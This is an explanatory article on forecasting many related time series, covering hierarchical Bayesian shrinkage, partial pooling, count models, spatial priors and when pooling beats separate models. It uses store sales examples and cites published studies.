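# Sharing information across many related time series: hierarchical Bayesian priors and matrix factorisation in forecasting

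## What can related time series teach a forecaster about one another?

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity at regular intervals, such as a shop's weekly sales or a state's monthly employment. Forecasters often have many series of the same kind, and any one of them may be too short or too noisy to forecast well by itself. Several methods use the whole group. A hierarchical Bayesian prior pulls the parameters of each series towards values typical of the group. Matrix factorisation represents every series as a mixture of a few shared time patterns. Reconciliation adjusts the forecasts so that they add up correctly, for instance so that the sales forecasts for individual stores sum to the forecast for their region.

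Groups of related series can be very large. *Effective Bayesian Modeling of Groups of Related Count Time Series* (Chapados, 2014) gives the example of a chain with 1,000 stores and 100,000 items, which needs regular forecasts for 100 million series. Individual series tend to be short, and many weekly and monthly demand series have only 30 to 100 observations.

### One product, many stores

Suppose a chain sells one brand of insect spray at 100 stores. Ninety-five of them have three years of weekly sales records, and five opened four weeks ago. The natural way to lay out the data is a table with one row per store and one column per week. Here are four of the stores, which together make up one region (the numbers are invented):

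| Store | Week 1 | … | Week 153 | Week 154 | Week 155 | Week 156 | Week 157 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | … | 40 | 44 | 66 | 47 | ? |
| B | 9 | … | 10 | 11 | 17 | 12 | ? |
| C | 19 | … | 21 | 20 | 31 | 22 | ? |
| D (new) | – | … | 8 | 9 | 14 | 9 | ? |
| Region | 66 | … | 79 | 84 | 128 | 90 | ? |

The store rows form a matrix $Y$ with $N$ rows and $T$ columns, where the entry $y_{i,t}$ is the sales of store $i$ in week $t$. Forecasting means filling in the columns to the right of the last observed one. Chapados worked with real data much like this example, 24 weekly series of bug-spray sales from the stores of a large US retailer, each 66 weeks long.

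Store D is the hard case because it has only four weeks of data. A forecaster can't tell from those weeks what happens in winter, or whether the jump from 9 to 14 in week 155 was growth, a discount or luck. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, describe this shortage of data as the one real weakness of modelling each series separately. With so few observations, even a basic linear model overfits, meaning that it reproduces the accidents of the sample and then forecasts badly. Forecasters compensate by supplying the missing knowledge by hand, such as a seasonal shape or a calendar of holidays, but this is slow even for one store and impractical for a million series.

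### What the stores have in common

The other rows of the table can help with store D, but they contain more than one kind of help. A very simple model of weekly sales makes the difference visible:

$$y_{i,t} = c_i + \phi_i\, y_{i,t-1} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Sales this week equal a constant plus a fraction $\phi_i$ of last week's sales, plus a shock $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ that can't be predicted from the past. A realistic model would add seasonal terms.

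Stores have *similar dynamics* when their parameters are alike, so that their sales peak in the same months and fade at the same speed after a good week. Two stores in different countries could have nearly the same parameters and never have a good week at the same time. Chapados uses "weak coupling" for this situation, where stores of one chain share a seasonal pattern but their sales are not strongly correlated from week to week. A forecaster can still use the pattern at stores A, B and C to predict winter sales at store D.

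*Co-movement* concerns the shocks $\varepsilon_{i,t}$. A heatwave in week 155 lifts sales at all four stores, whether or not their parameters are alike. The other stores' sales then help explain the jump at store D, since a jump that happened everywhere was probably not D's own growth. If the heatwave ends on Sunday and has no lasting effect, knowing that it affected every store does little to improve the forecast for week 157. Co-movement helps the forecast when the common movement persists, or when some stores react earlier than others. In the second case, the past of an early-reacting series improves the forecast of a later one beyond what the later series' own past offers. Economists call this lead-lag relation Granger causality.

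*Known sums* hold by definition. The region's sales equal A plus B plus C plus D every week, even if the four stores have nothing else in common, so this relation doesn't need to be estimated. It still carries information because the levels have different strengths. As the textbook chapter *Forecasting hierarchies* explains, low-level series are detailed but noisy, while high-level series are less noisy but can lack detail. Forecasts made separately at each level usually don't add up, even though past sales always do. Forecasts that do add up are called coherent (Bertani, Jensen and Satopää, 2025, *Joint Bottom-Up Method for Probabilistic Forecasting of Hierarchical Time Series*).

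"Related" usually refers only to the dynamics and co-movement of the series. *Forecasting Related Time Series* (2026), an article that combines hierarchical priors with common factors, defines series as related if they follow similar random processes, depend on one another statistically, or both. In seminar slides of the same title for the same project, Müller and Watson (2025) describe a separate benefit of each property. Similar processes let a forecaster borrow information about parameter values, and correlation lets the forecaster exploit leads and lags. Their data are employment growth in the US states, industrial production in 16 European countries and inflation in 17 sectors of consumer spending, so macroeconomists also face the problem in the store example.

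The idea of sharing information across related series is older than the current methods. *Bayesian forecasting for seemingly unrelated time series*, an article on local government revenue, deals with units that do not influence one another but are affected by the same outside forces, such as the business cycle. It argues for a joint method because treating such units separately may lose useful information.

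Heterogeneity, meaning real differences between stores, works against sharing. Store A is four times the size of B, and a beach store may sell most of its spray in August, while sales in the rest of the chain peak in June. Some of the differences in the table are real and others are noise, and most disagreements about sharing arise because short histories make it hard to tell which is which.

### One model per store, or one for all

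A *local model* is fitted to one series using only that series' data, while a *global model* is one forecasting function fitted to all series in the group. Suppose a model predicts a week's sales from the previous three weeks' sales, using a weight for each week and a constant, so it has four unknown numbers. To fit it, a forecaster cuts a store's history into overlapping four-week windows, each with three inputs and one target. Store A, with 156 weeks, yields 153 windows. Store D yields only one, which cannot determine the four unknowns because infinitely many combinations of values fit it perfectly.

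The global version stacks the windows of all 100 stores into one table of 14,540 rows and fits the four unknowns once. Store D then gets the same function as every other store, but a different forecast, because the function takes D's own last three weeks as input. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) stress in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that training uses every series, but the prediction for one series uses only the lagged values of that series.

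*Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues, 2022) uses "local" and "global" to describe how a forecaster estimates the parameters, and "univariate" and "multivariate" to describe whether the model contains explicit dependence between the series. A global model therefore need not account for co-movement, and can treat the forecasts for different stores as independent. The paper also describes local and global as two extremes, with hybrids between them that estimate some parameters from the whole group and some from each series.

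Few forecasters once favoured global models, but according to *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), most forecasting studies now include at least a benchmark comparison with one.

### Pooling, bias and variance

Statisticians describe the same range of choices by how much they pool parameters. Let $\theta_i$ be the true percentage by which a discount raises sales of the spray at store $i$. Complete pooling gives all stores the same $\theta$. No pooling gives each store its own $\theta_i$, unrelated to the others. Partial pooling gives each store its own $\theta_i$ but draws it towards a common value.

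A case study from Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, places all three on one scale, the variance of a population from which the individual values are drawn. If the variance is zero, every store has the same value, which is complete pooling. If it is infinite, one store's value carries no information about another's, which is no pooling. Partial pooling is everything in between. A hierarchical prior is a distribution over the $\theta_i$ whose centre and spread the forecaster estimates from the group, so the data influence how strongly the stores' estimates are pooled.

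The terms "global" and "local" overlap with "pooling" and "no pooling" but don't match them exactly. *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) equates global with pooling and local with no pooling, then takes a middle approach by training global models on smaller, better-matched groups of series. A hierarchical prior also falls between the two, but it gives every store its own parameter and pulls that parameter only partway toward the group.

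The case for basing store D's estimate partly on other stores' data depends on two kinds of error. *Bias* is how far an estimate lies from the truth on average, over many imagined repetitions of the data. *Variance* is how much the estimate changes from one repetition to the next. An estimate's expected squared error is the square of its bias plus its variance.

Suppose the true effect of a discount is 30% at store D and 20% on average across the chain. Store D has had only one discount week, and an estimate from that week alone is unbiased but has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so its expected squared error is $20^2 = 400$. The chain average is 10 points too low for D, but it varies little because it is based on 95 established stores. Its expected squared error is therefore about $10^2 = 100$, which makes it the better estimate despite its bias. A weighted average, with one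 fifth of the weight on D's own estimate and four fifths on the chain average, reduces the expected squared error further, to 80.

The chain average loses this advantage as D gathers more data. After 25 discount weeks with independent errors, the standard deviation of D's own estimate falls to 4 points and its expected squared error to 16, so using the chain average instead now increases the expected error. The teaching page *Aspirin*, which applies a hierarchical model to six medical studies, describes the same trade-off, in which borrowing strength adds some bias by moving each study's mean towards the common mean but makes the estimates more precise.

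The calculation used the true value of 30%, which no forecaster knows. A forecaster has to use the spread among the other stores to estimate how far a new store is likely to lie from the chain average, and that spread reflects both real differences between stores and noise.

### Two meanings of "hierarchical"

Forecasters use the word "hierarchical" for two unrelated things. In Bayesian statistics, it describes a prior with levels, in which each store's parameters come from a distribution that has parameters of its own. In much of the forecasting literature, it describes a set of series in which some are sums of others. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) uses it this way for the contest's data, 42,840 series of "hierarchical unit sales" from Walmart, in which sales of 3,049 products at 10 stores add up to totals for departments, categories and states.

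A model can have a hierarchical prior without an aggregation structure, and vice versa, so it is safer to use these separate names. Chapados's model for store sales has a hierarchical prior but does not require forecasts to add up across levels. The contest's main benchmark fits a separate exponential smoothing model (a weighted average of past sales that favours recent weeks) to each product in each store, with no shared parameters, then adds up these forecasts to get the totals at every higher level.

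### Testing a forecast

How well a model fits past data is a poor guide to how well it forecasts, especially when the model is flexible. Forecasters therefore hide the end of the data, fit the model to what came before, and compare its forecasts with the hidden values. The last date the model may use is the forecast origin, and the time from there to the week being forecast is the horizon.

Testing forecasts from one origin is seldom enough. Svetunkov (2025) points out in *Rolling Origin* that a single test period may contain an outlier or a sudden shift in level, and a poor model can win because of it. A heatwave in the test week would do that in the store example. The usual remedy is to repeat the test from successive dates. The forecaster makes a forecast from week 120, reveals week 121, forecasts again, and so on, either refitting the model along the way or only giving it the new data.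 Economists call the results pseudo-out-of-sample forecasts because the "future" had already happened when they ran the test.

Hewamalage and colleagues warn that when a model learns across series that do not line up in time, the training data from one series can contain the future of another. For example, a heatwave in week 155 may fall within store A's training data and store B's test period. The model is then trained on data from the heatwave, though its forecasts for store B are supposed to be made without that information.

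The error is the actual value minus the forecast, and several measures summarise many errors in one number. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight. Errors of 2, 2, 2 and 2 give 2 on both measures. Errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 still give an MAE of 2, but an RMSE of about 2.6.

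The choice also changes which forecast is best, because squared error rewards forecasts of the mean and absolute error rewards forecasts of the median. If a small store sells 0, 0, 0, 1 and 9 units of a product over five weeks, the mean is 2 and the median is 0. A constant forecast of 2 has a lower RMSE than a forecast of 0 (3.5 against 4.0) but a higher MAE (2.8 against 2.0). A manager who followed the forecast with the lower MAE would never stock the product. Series full of zeros are common in retail.

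A manager deciding how much to stock may prefer a high quantile to either of these: a number that sales will stay below in, say, 95% of weeks. Quantile loss scores such forecasts. For the quantile $q$, an actual value $y$ and a forecast $\hat{y}$, it is

$$L_q(y,\hat{y}) = \begin{cases} q\,|y-\hat{y}| & \text{if } y \ge \hat{y} \\ (1-q)\,|y-\hat{y}| & \text{if } y < \hat{y} \end{cases}$$

With $q = 0.95$, a forecast ten cans too low has a loss of 9.5, and a forecast ten cans too high has a loss of 0.5. The 95% quantile is the forecast with the lowest average loss. With $q = 0.5$, the loss is half the absolute error, whether the forecast is too high or too low.

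These measures can't be compared across stores of different sizes. A 10% miss at store A is about as many cans as a 40% miss at store B, so A can dominate an average. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* raises this problem of scale and cites an early-1980s survey of 145 forecasting experts, in which practitioners chose RMSE more often than any other measure even though it depends on the units. Forecasters often address the problem by dividing a method's error by that of a simple benchmark on the same data. A ratio of 0.95 means the method's error is 5% lower than the benchmark's.

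The benchmark matters as much as the ratio. The simplest is the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value. For seasonal data, the seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same week a year earlier. Hewamalage and colleagues insist on such comparisons because some series are close to random walks, where each value is the last one plus an unpredictable step, and no method can truly beat the naive forecast on those. Müller and Watson use a stronger benchmark, a separate regression of each series on its own last 12 months, so their ratios directly measure what their joint model adds to a local one. They compute the ratio both for all US states together and for each state, because a method can lower a group's overall error while raising the error of its most unusual members.

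## How does a hierarchical prior share information between series?

A hierarchical prior moves a new store's estimates a long way towards the group average and barely changes those of a store with a long sales record. In the simplest case, the only unknown for each store is its average weekly sales, but the same arithmetic applies to seasonal patterns and promotion effects.

### How far an estimate moves

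Suppose sales at store $i$ vary around a constant mean $\theta_i$ with variance $\sigma^2$. If the weeks are independent, the average of $n$ weeks, $\bar y_i$, has variance $\sigma^2/n$ around $\theta_i$. The hierarchical prior adds a second assumption, that the store means themselves follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. Bayes' rule multiplies the two densities, so the most probable value of $\theta_i$ is the one that minimises

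$$\frac{(\bar y_i-\theta_i)^2}{\sigma^2/n}+\frac{(\theta_i-\mu)^2}{\tau^2}$$

A value far from the store's own average makes the left term large, and a value far from the group mean makes the right term large. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat\theta_i = w_i\,\bar y_i+(1-w_i)\,\mu, \qquad w_i=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}$$

Take a noise variance $\sigma^2$ of 100, a between-store variance $\tau^2$ of 25 and a group mean of 50. For a store whose own average is 70, the estimate depends on how many weeks lie behind that average:

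| Weeks of data | Weight on own average | Estimate | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 54 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 60 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 66 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 69.2 | 1.0 |

The weight can also be written as $n/(n+\sigma^2/\tau^2)$. Here $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ is 4, so the group counts for as much as four extra weeks of data averaging 50. Insurers have long used the same expression to set premiums, and Bai and Chu (2025) identify it in *When Does Pooling Pay?* as the classical "credibility" weight. The formula also gives the one-fifth weight on store D's own estimate in the discount example, with the squared gap of 100 in place of $\tau^2$ and a noise variance of 400.

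The prior affects the width of a forecast interval as well as its centre. After four weeks, the store's own average has a variance of 25 around the true mean, and using the prior reduces the variance of the estimate to 12.5. The forecast of next week's sales then has a variance of 112.5 (100 from weekly noise and 12.5 from uncertainty about the mean), compared with 125 without the prior.

Weekly errors are rarely independent, though. If good weeks tend to follow good weeks, four weeks carry less information than four independent weeks would, so the formula gives the store's own data too much weight.

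The same weighting works for any parameter if we replace $\sigma^2/n$ with the variance of the store's own estimate of that parameter. A store with 156 weeks of sales but only one discount week has plenty of data about its mean and almost none about its response to discounts, so the prior barely changes its estimated mean but moves its estimated discount effect most of the way to the group value.

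Statisticians usually trace the general method to *Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model* (Lindley and Smith, 1972). Lindley and Smith justified the prior by exchangeability, the judgement that nothing known in advance distinguishes one member of the group from another. They also reported an early test at 22 colleges, in which regressions fitted to 1968 data predicted students' 1969 grades from four test scores. With all the data, the hierarchical prior lowered the mean squared error by less than 2% compared with separate regressions, from 0.560 to 0.550. With a random quarter of the data, it lowered the error from 0.621 to 0.560, about what separate regressions achieved with all the data.

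### Learning the spread from the group

The forecaster has to estimate all three quantities in the formula from the data. The average of the store averages estimates $\mu$, and the variation within each store's record estimates $\sigma^2$. The spread of the true means, $\tau^2$, is harder to estimate because the forecaster sees only the store averages, which noise has spread further apart.

Suppose 20 stores have four weeks of data each and their averages have a sample variance $S^2$ of 50. Noise alone would produce a variance of $100/4 = 25$. Noise and real differences add up, so the remaining 25 is an estimate of $\tau^2$:

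$$\hat\tau^2=\max\left(0,\; S^2-\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)$$

If the variance between stores is estimated from the shrunken averages, the estimate must also include the uncertainty that remains about each store's true mean. In the example, a weight of one half halves every distance from the group mean, so the shrunken averages have a variance of 12.5. The remaining uncertainty adds another 12.5, which brings the total back to 25, and repeating the calculation leaves it there. Without that addition, putting 12.5 back into the formula lowers the weight to one third and the variance to 5.6, and further rounds take the variance to zero. Lindley and Smith ran into a form of this problem. Without some prior information about the variance, every effect in their model is zero at the jointly most probable values.

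Plugging one estimate of $\tau^2$ into the formula is called empirical Bayes. A fully Bayesian analysis puts priors on $\mu$ and $\tau^2$ and averages the results over their plausible values. The two approaches give nearly the same answer with thousands of series, which are enough to estimate $\tau^2$ precisely, but they can differ a lot with only a handful.

### When the group misleads

With few series, $\hat\tau^2$ can easily come out as exactly zero even though the stores differ. Bai and Chu derive an approximation for the probability of this, where $m$ is the number of series and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function:

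$$\Pr(\hat\tau^2=0)\approx\Phi\!\left(-\rho\sqrt{\tfrac{m-1}{2}}\right),\qquad \rho=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}$$

In the example, $\rho$ is one half, so the chance is about 24% with five stores, 6% with 20 and negligible with 100. More weeks per store also reduce it. When it happens, every store's weight on its own average falls to zero and partial pooling becomes complete pooling. Lindley and Smith described the difficulty similarly, noting that when the real differences are small compared with the residual variation, the data contain little information about those differences.

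Forecasters often give older weeks less weight because demand drifts, but this makes the problem worse. If each week counts 95% as much as the one after it, a store never has more than 20 weeks' worth of evidence, however long its record. In the example, its own average then never gets more than $20/24$, or 83%, of the weight. Bai and Chu point out that the prior therefore keeps its influence on series with long records, and that the noise in the averages never fades away, which makes real differences between series harder to detect.

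The effect of an extreme series depends on the size of the group. If a store with an average of 150 over four weeks joins the 20 stores above, the sample variance rises from 50 to 524 and $\hat\tau^2$ rises to about 499. Every store then keeps 95% of the weight on its own average, so the stores share almost no information. In a group of 2,000 similar stores, the extreme store would barely change $\hat\tau^2$, and the harm would be to its own estimate, which would drop from 150 to about 105.

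Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, study a famous case in which shrinkage pulled the estimate for an exceptional individual too far toward the group average. In 1970 the baseball player Roberto Clemente got a hit in 40% of his first 45 at-bats, while a group of 18 players averaged 26.5%. Standard shrinkage predicted 29.0% for the rest of his season, but he hit 34.6%. Shrinkage still improved the predictions for the 18 players overall. Frank Robinson, for instance, started at 37.8% and fell back to 29.8%.

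The normal prior causes this problem because its pull toward the group mean grows in proportion to the distance from that mean, without limit. Pericchi and Perez replace it with heavier-tailed priors, which give exceptional values more probability. The pull levels off at a maximum under a double exponential prior, and falls toward zero for values far enough from the mean under a Cauchy-like prior. In their analysis, suitable heavy-tailed priors had lower squared error than the classical James–Stein shrinkage estimator. The 80% predictive intervals from these priors also contained Clemente's final average, which the intervals from the usual priors missed.

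A single prior can move estimates in the wrong direction when the series fall into subgroups it ignores. Suppose half the stores are coastal, with means near 60, and half are inland, with means near 40, with a variance of 4 within each half. A single prior for all the stores is centred at 50, where there are no stores, and has a variance of about 104. If a coastal store averages 56 over its first four weeks, this prior moves the estimate down to 54.8, whereas a prior for coastal stores alone would move it up to 59.4.

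A forecaster who knows the subgroups can build them into the prior. Lindley and Smith give the example of a field trial with control and experimental varieties of a crop, where it may be sensible to treat the varieties as exchangeable within each kind but not across the two. If the subgroups are unknown, the model has to infer them. Clark and Huber (2026), in *Clustered Local Projections for Short and Ultra-Short Time Series*, use a mixture prior, which assigns each series to one of several clusters with some probability and pulls it towards the mean of its cluster. The data determine how many clusters the model uses. A further layer of the prior pulls the cluster means towards a common centre, so that even the estimates for a cluster with only one or two members use information from the other clusters.

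Clark and Huber estimate how prices respond to economic shocks, such as a cut in oil supply, and do not test forecasts. In their simulations, the mixture prior roughly halved the mean absolute error for short series compared with separate estimation. For long series, its accuracy stayed within 5 to 7% of separate estimation. Forcing one common response on all series produced visible bias. They then applied the model to 43 US price series, the shortest of which had 33 usable observations at the longest horizon. The model grouped the series into six or seven clusters.

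The halving includes any gain that pooling without clusters would have given, so it doesn't measure the value of the clusters alone. Bai and Chu's results suggest that this value can be small. They shifted groups of series in three real datasets by known amounts and then gave their model the correct grouping. Forecast loss fell by at most 0.4%, because the estimate of $\tau^2$ in the single pool had already grown to absorb the differences. The effect is also small in the coastal example, where the single prior moves the estimate the wrong way by only 1.2 cans.

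### Shrinkage for counts

Normal distributions suit large numbers, but many retail series consist mostly of zeros with an occasional sale. The arithmetic of shrinkage for such series is just as short. In the model of Gudavadze (2026), in *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure*, the count in each period follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for independent random events, with a rate $\lambda_i$ for each series. The rates follow a gamma distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, estimated from the whole group. After $Y_i$ events in $S_i$ days of observation, the estimated daily rate is

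$$\hat\lambda_i=\frac{a+Y_i}{b+S_i}$$

The weight on the series' own rate is $S_i/(b+S_i)$, so $b$ has the same role as the four extra weeks in the earlier example. If $a=1.2$ and $b=8$, the group's average rate is 0.15 a day, and a product with no sales in its first 14 days gets an estimate of $1.2/22$, or 0.055 a day. Its own record alone would give a rate of zero, which implies that it will never sell. The forecaster still has to check whether the product was in stock on the days with no sales, because a day with an empty shelf provides no evidence about demand and should not count towards $S_i$.

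Gudavadze simulated 400 airline routes with 14 days of history each and an average rate of 0.15, and scored the forecasts by negative log-likelihood. A lower score is better and means that the forecast gave higher probability to what happened. Partial pooling scored 0.525, one shared rate 0.585 and separate rates 0.731. But separate rates had the lowest mean absolute error, 0.304 against 0.316 for partial pooling. That fits the earlier point about medians, since absolute error is lower for forecasts close to zero when most actual values are zero.

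### A full model of store sales

These examples treat each store's level as constant. Chapados builds a model in which the level changes over time and sales depend on the season and on promotions, and puts hierarchical priors on nearly all the parameters.

In the model, the sales count follows a negative binomial distribution with mean $m_{i,t}$ and size parameter $\alpha_i$. Its variance is $m_{i,t}+m_{i,t}^2/\alpha_i$, so with a mean of 10 and $\alpha_i=5$ the variance is 30, three times that of a Poisson distribution with the same mean. This suits sales, which usually vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. Chapados also raises the probability of zero sales to account for causes such as empty shelves.

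The logarithm of the mean has two parts, a level that drifts and a set of known influences:

$$\log m_{i,t}=\eta_{i,t}+x_{i,t}'\theta_i$$

$$\eta_{i,t}=\mu_i+\phi_i(\eta_{i,t-1}-\mu_i)+\varepsilon_{i,t}$$

The level $\eta_{i,t}$ is latent, meaning that the model infers it from sales. It follows a first-order autoregression, which returns towards the store's long-run level $\mu_i$ at a speed set by $\phi_i$, so a recent rise in sales has less effect on forecasts further ahead. With $\phi_i=0.8$, a store selling 50% above its usual level would be about 23% above it three weeks later if there were no new shocks.

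The vector $x_{i,t}$ contains things the forecaster knows in advance, such as the season or a planned promotion, and $\theta_i$ contains their effects. Because the sum is on the log scale, each effect multiplies sales. A promotion coefficient of 0.26 raises expected sales by 30% whether the store usually sells 10 cans or 40. Stores A and B can therefore have the same promotion effect even though A sells four times as much.

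The stores share information through their priors. Each store's effects $\theta_i$ come from a normal distribution around a group value $\bar\theta$, and each long-run level $\mu_i$ comes from one around a group level. The parameters for reversion speed, shock size and extra variability also come from distributions whose parameters are common to the group. Four weeks of data from store D provide some evidence about its level but hardly any about its winter sales, so the model takes D's seasonal pattern almost entirely from the other stores and adapts the level to D's own data. Each store also has its own parameter for how closely its effects stay near $\bar\theta$. This gives the prior slightly heavier tails than a normal distribution, so unusual stores are pulled a little less toward the group. Once the group's parameters are fixed, the model treats the stores as independent.

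No formula gives the posterior distribution of so many linked unknowns. The usual solution is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws thousands of parameter sets in proportion to their posterior probability. Chapados uses the much faster Laplace approximation. An optimiser finds the most probable set of values, and a normal distribution centred there approximates the posterior. The curvature at the peak determines the spread of this distribution, so a sharp peak means little uncertainty. The calculation is fast because each week's level is directly linked only to the adjacent weeks and the store's long-run level, so most entries in the matrix of second derivatives are zero.

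Searching for a joint peak can make the spread between stores collapse to zero, a risk Lindley and Smith identified. Chapados's priors prevent this for the long-run levels by keeping their variance between 0.1 and 1 on the log scale, so the data can set the strength of pooling only within that range.

On a single series, the Laplace approximation took a few seconds, and a comparable MCMC run took about 30 times as long. The two posteriors looked alike, although the Laplace approximation slightly understated the uncertainty about future levels. The two methods forecast about equally well. For bug-spray sales eight weeks ahead, with seasonal effects in the model, the Laplace approximation had a lower negative log-likelihood than MCMC (2.27 against 2.36) but a higher relative squared error (0.71 against 0.69).

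### Twenty stores with four weeks of history

To test the sharing itself, Chapados took the 24 bug-spray series and cut 20 of them down to the four observations just before the forecast period. The other four kept their full history. One version of the model fitted each series separately, and another fitted all 24 together. The results are averages over the 20 shortened series, with squared and absolute errors divided by measures of variation in the training data:

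| | Negative log-likelihood | Relative squared error | Relative absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 79.04 | 7.69 | 2.13 |
| Joint model | 72.77 | 4.13 | 1.75 |

Joint fitting lowered the squared error by 46% and the absolute error by 18%. Plots for individual stores show that the gain came from series with few observations. With four observations, a model fitted to one store alone could do little better than a flat line, while the joint model forecast a plausible seasonal pattern that it had learned from the complete series.

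The conditions were close to ideal for sharing, because all the series recorded the same seasonal product at the same retailer and the separate models could not learn a seasonal pattern. Chapados did not test complete pooling, which would have given all 24 stores an identical seasonal pattern. That might have worked just as well, so the results support sharing in general more than partial pooling in particular.

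In the main accuracy comparisons in the same paper, Chapados fitted every series separately, in groups of one, so the results are not further evidence for sharing. The model has a better negative log-likelihood than exponential smoothing and the other standard methods tested on the bug-spray data, on glue-stick sales at 2,033 locations and on demand for 3,055 spare parts. The gains come from the count distribution, the drifting level and, for bug spray, the seasonal effects.

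### Borrowing from neighbours

Recent work keeps the shrinkage formula and changes which series form the group, or combines such priors with common factors, as Müller and Watson do. In Olayinka and Nandram (2026), in *Bayesian Predictive Inference for Multiple Series with Correlated Spatial Priors*, the group is a map. Each area has its own first-order autoregression, with an intercept and a coefficient on last year's value. Both are the sum of a common value and a deviation for that area, and the prior ties each deviation to those of adjacent areas. For a deviation $\nu_i$ in an area with $d_i$ neighbours, the basic form of this prior is

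$$\nu_i \mid \text{neighbours}\;\sim\; N\!\left(\rho\,\bar\nu_{\text{neighbours}},\ \frac{\tau^2}{d_i}\right)$$

The estimate of an area's deviation from the common value moves towards $\rho$ times the average of its neighbours' deviations, and an area with more neighbours has a tighter prior. If $\rho$ is zero, location has no effect and every area's estimate moves towards the common value. The model estimates $\rho$ from the data. Statisticians call this a conditional autoregressive prior, and it had long been standard for mapping disease rates. In their version, Olayinka and Nandram also link each area's autoregressive coefficient to the intercepts of the area and its neighbours.

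The spatial prior was tested on average hourly earnings in 20 Californian metropolitan areas from 2003 to 2024, with the final year held back for testing. It reduced the RMSE by a median of 30.8% compared with an ordinary hierarchical prior that ignores location, although it did worse in a few areas.

That figure is a weaker measure of the forecasts' accuracy than it seems. Olayinka and Nandram calculate the RMSE over draws from the predictive distribution, so a narrower distribution lowers it even if the centre comes no closer to the truth. In the ten areas for which they print full forecasts, the centre of the forecast missed actual earnings by an average of 45 cents with the spatial prior, 43 cents with the ordinary hierarchical prior and 82 cents with separate models. Sharing information therefore roughly halved the error, but making the prior spatial did not improve the point forecasts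 further. It did narrow the 95% intervals, which still contained the actual value in all ten areas. However, one test year is weak evidence about the intervals, because neighbouring areas have good and bad years together.

The group can also follow an aggregation structure. *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (Nugteren, Abolghasemi and colleagues, 2026) gives a parent series and its children, such as a state and its regions, a common prior. Regions in the same state then share information directly, while regions in different states share it through a higher layer. A state's total is usually less noisy than its regions, so it can make their estimates more stable. Nugteren and colleagues found improved accuracy on simulated data and Australian domestic tourism data, using a model that also penalises forecasts that don't add up across levels.

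### What the computation costs

The computation a hierarchical prior requires depends mostly on how much of the posterior the forecaster wants. Olayinka and Nandram use Gibbs sampling, a form of MCMC that draws one block of parameters at a time while holding the others fixed. Gibbs samplers explore the posterior slowly when two blocks depend strongly on each other, as the common coefficients and the area deviations do here. Olayinka and Nandram therefore draw the common coefficients from a distribution that averages over the deviations, then draw the deviations. Even so, 13,000 iterations took about 48 minutes on a desktop computer for 20 series with 22 annual values each.

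Empirical Bayes takes far less computation. Bai and Chu tested a model with one shared prior for how often a product sells and another for how much it sells when it does. The model needs only a few running totals per series, so it can take in new data by updating those totals, without being refitted. On five datasets with up to 5,000 series each, the whole test, including repeated updates, took less than 40 seconds per dataset on one processor core. A flexible alternative, a separate Gaussian process model for each series, took between 36 minutes and 2.4 hours on the four datasets where they ran it, using twelve parallel processes.

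Bai and Chu also ran full Gibbs sampling on the same hierarchical model, and it changed the average quantile loss by less than 0.1%. With thousands of series, the group-level parameters are nearly certain, so averaging over their remaining uncertainty barely improves the forecasts. That result doesn't apply to 20 metropolitan areas or five stores, where $\tau^2$ is uncertain and a plug-in estimate may be zero. Small groups are also the ones for which sampling is computationally practical.

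Bai and Chu's speed also depends on leaving out seasonal effects, promotions and latent autoregression, the parts that made Chapados resort to an approximation. At three seconds per series, a model as rich as Chapados's would need about eight hours on 10,000 cores for 100 million series. At Bai and Chu's rate, a single core would finish in about nine days.

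## When does pooling beat a separate model for each series?

A pooled model, which gives every series the same parameters, forecasts better on average than separate models when histories are short or when the true parameters are close together. With enough data per series, separate models win. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2026), in *Forecasting with panel data*, work out where the line falls. They then compare both extremes with several methods in between, using house prices and consumer prices. (A panel is the economists' name for a table of many units followed over time, like the table of stores.)

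### Two costs

Each series in their model follows its own regression:

$$y_{i,t}=\theta_i'w_{i,t}+\varepsilon_{i,t},\qquad \theta_i=\theta+\eta_i$$

The vector $w_{i,t}$ contains a constant and predictors that the forecaster already knows, such as last month's value. Each series has coefficients $\theta_i$, which are the sum of a common mean and that series' own deviation $\eta_i$. A forecast that used the exact $\theta_i$ would still miss by the shock $\varepsilon_{i,t}$, so every method's expected squared error is the noise variance $\sigma^2$ plus a non-negative amount that depends on the method.

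Separate models add an estimation error of $h/T$, where $T$ is the number of observations per series. With one predictor and the same noise variance in every series,

$$h=\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{s^2}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the predictor's value for the period being forecast, and $\bar x$ and $s^2$ are its mean and variance in the history. If the predictor equals its historical mean, an error in the slope does not affect the forecast, so only the uncertainty about the level matters. An unusually deep discount multiplies any error in the estimated discount effect.

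Pooling adds a heterogeneity error, $D$. With many series, the shared coefficients have almost no estimation error, but they are wrong for every series whose true coefficients differ from the mean. $D$ is roughly the average of $(w'\eta_i)^2$, the squared gap between the forecast from the shared coefficients and the forecast from the true ones. More data makes the shared coefficients more precise but does not remove this error, because the series remain just as different from each other.

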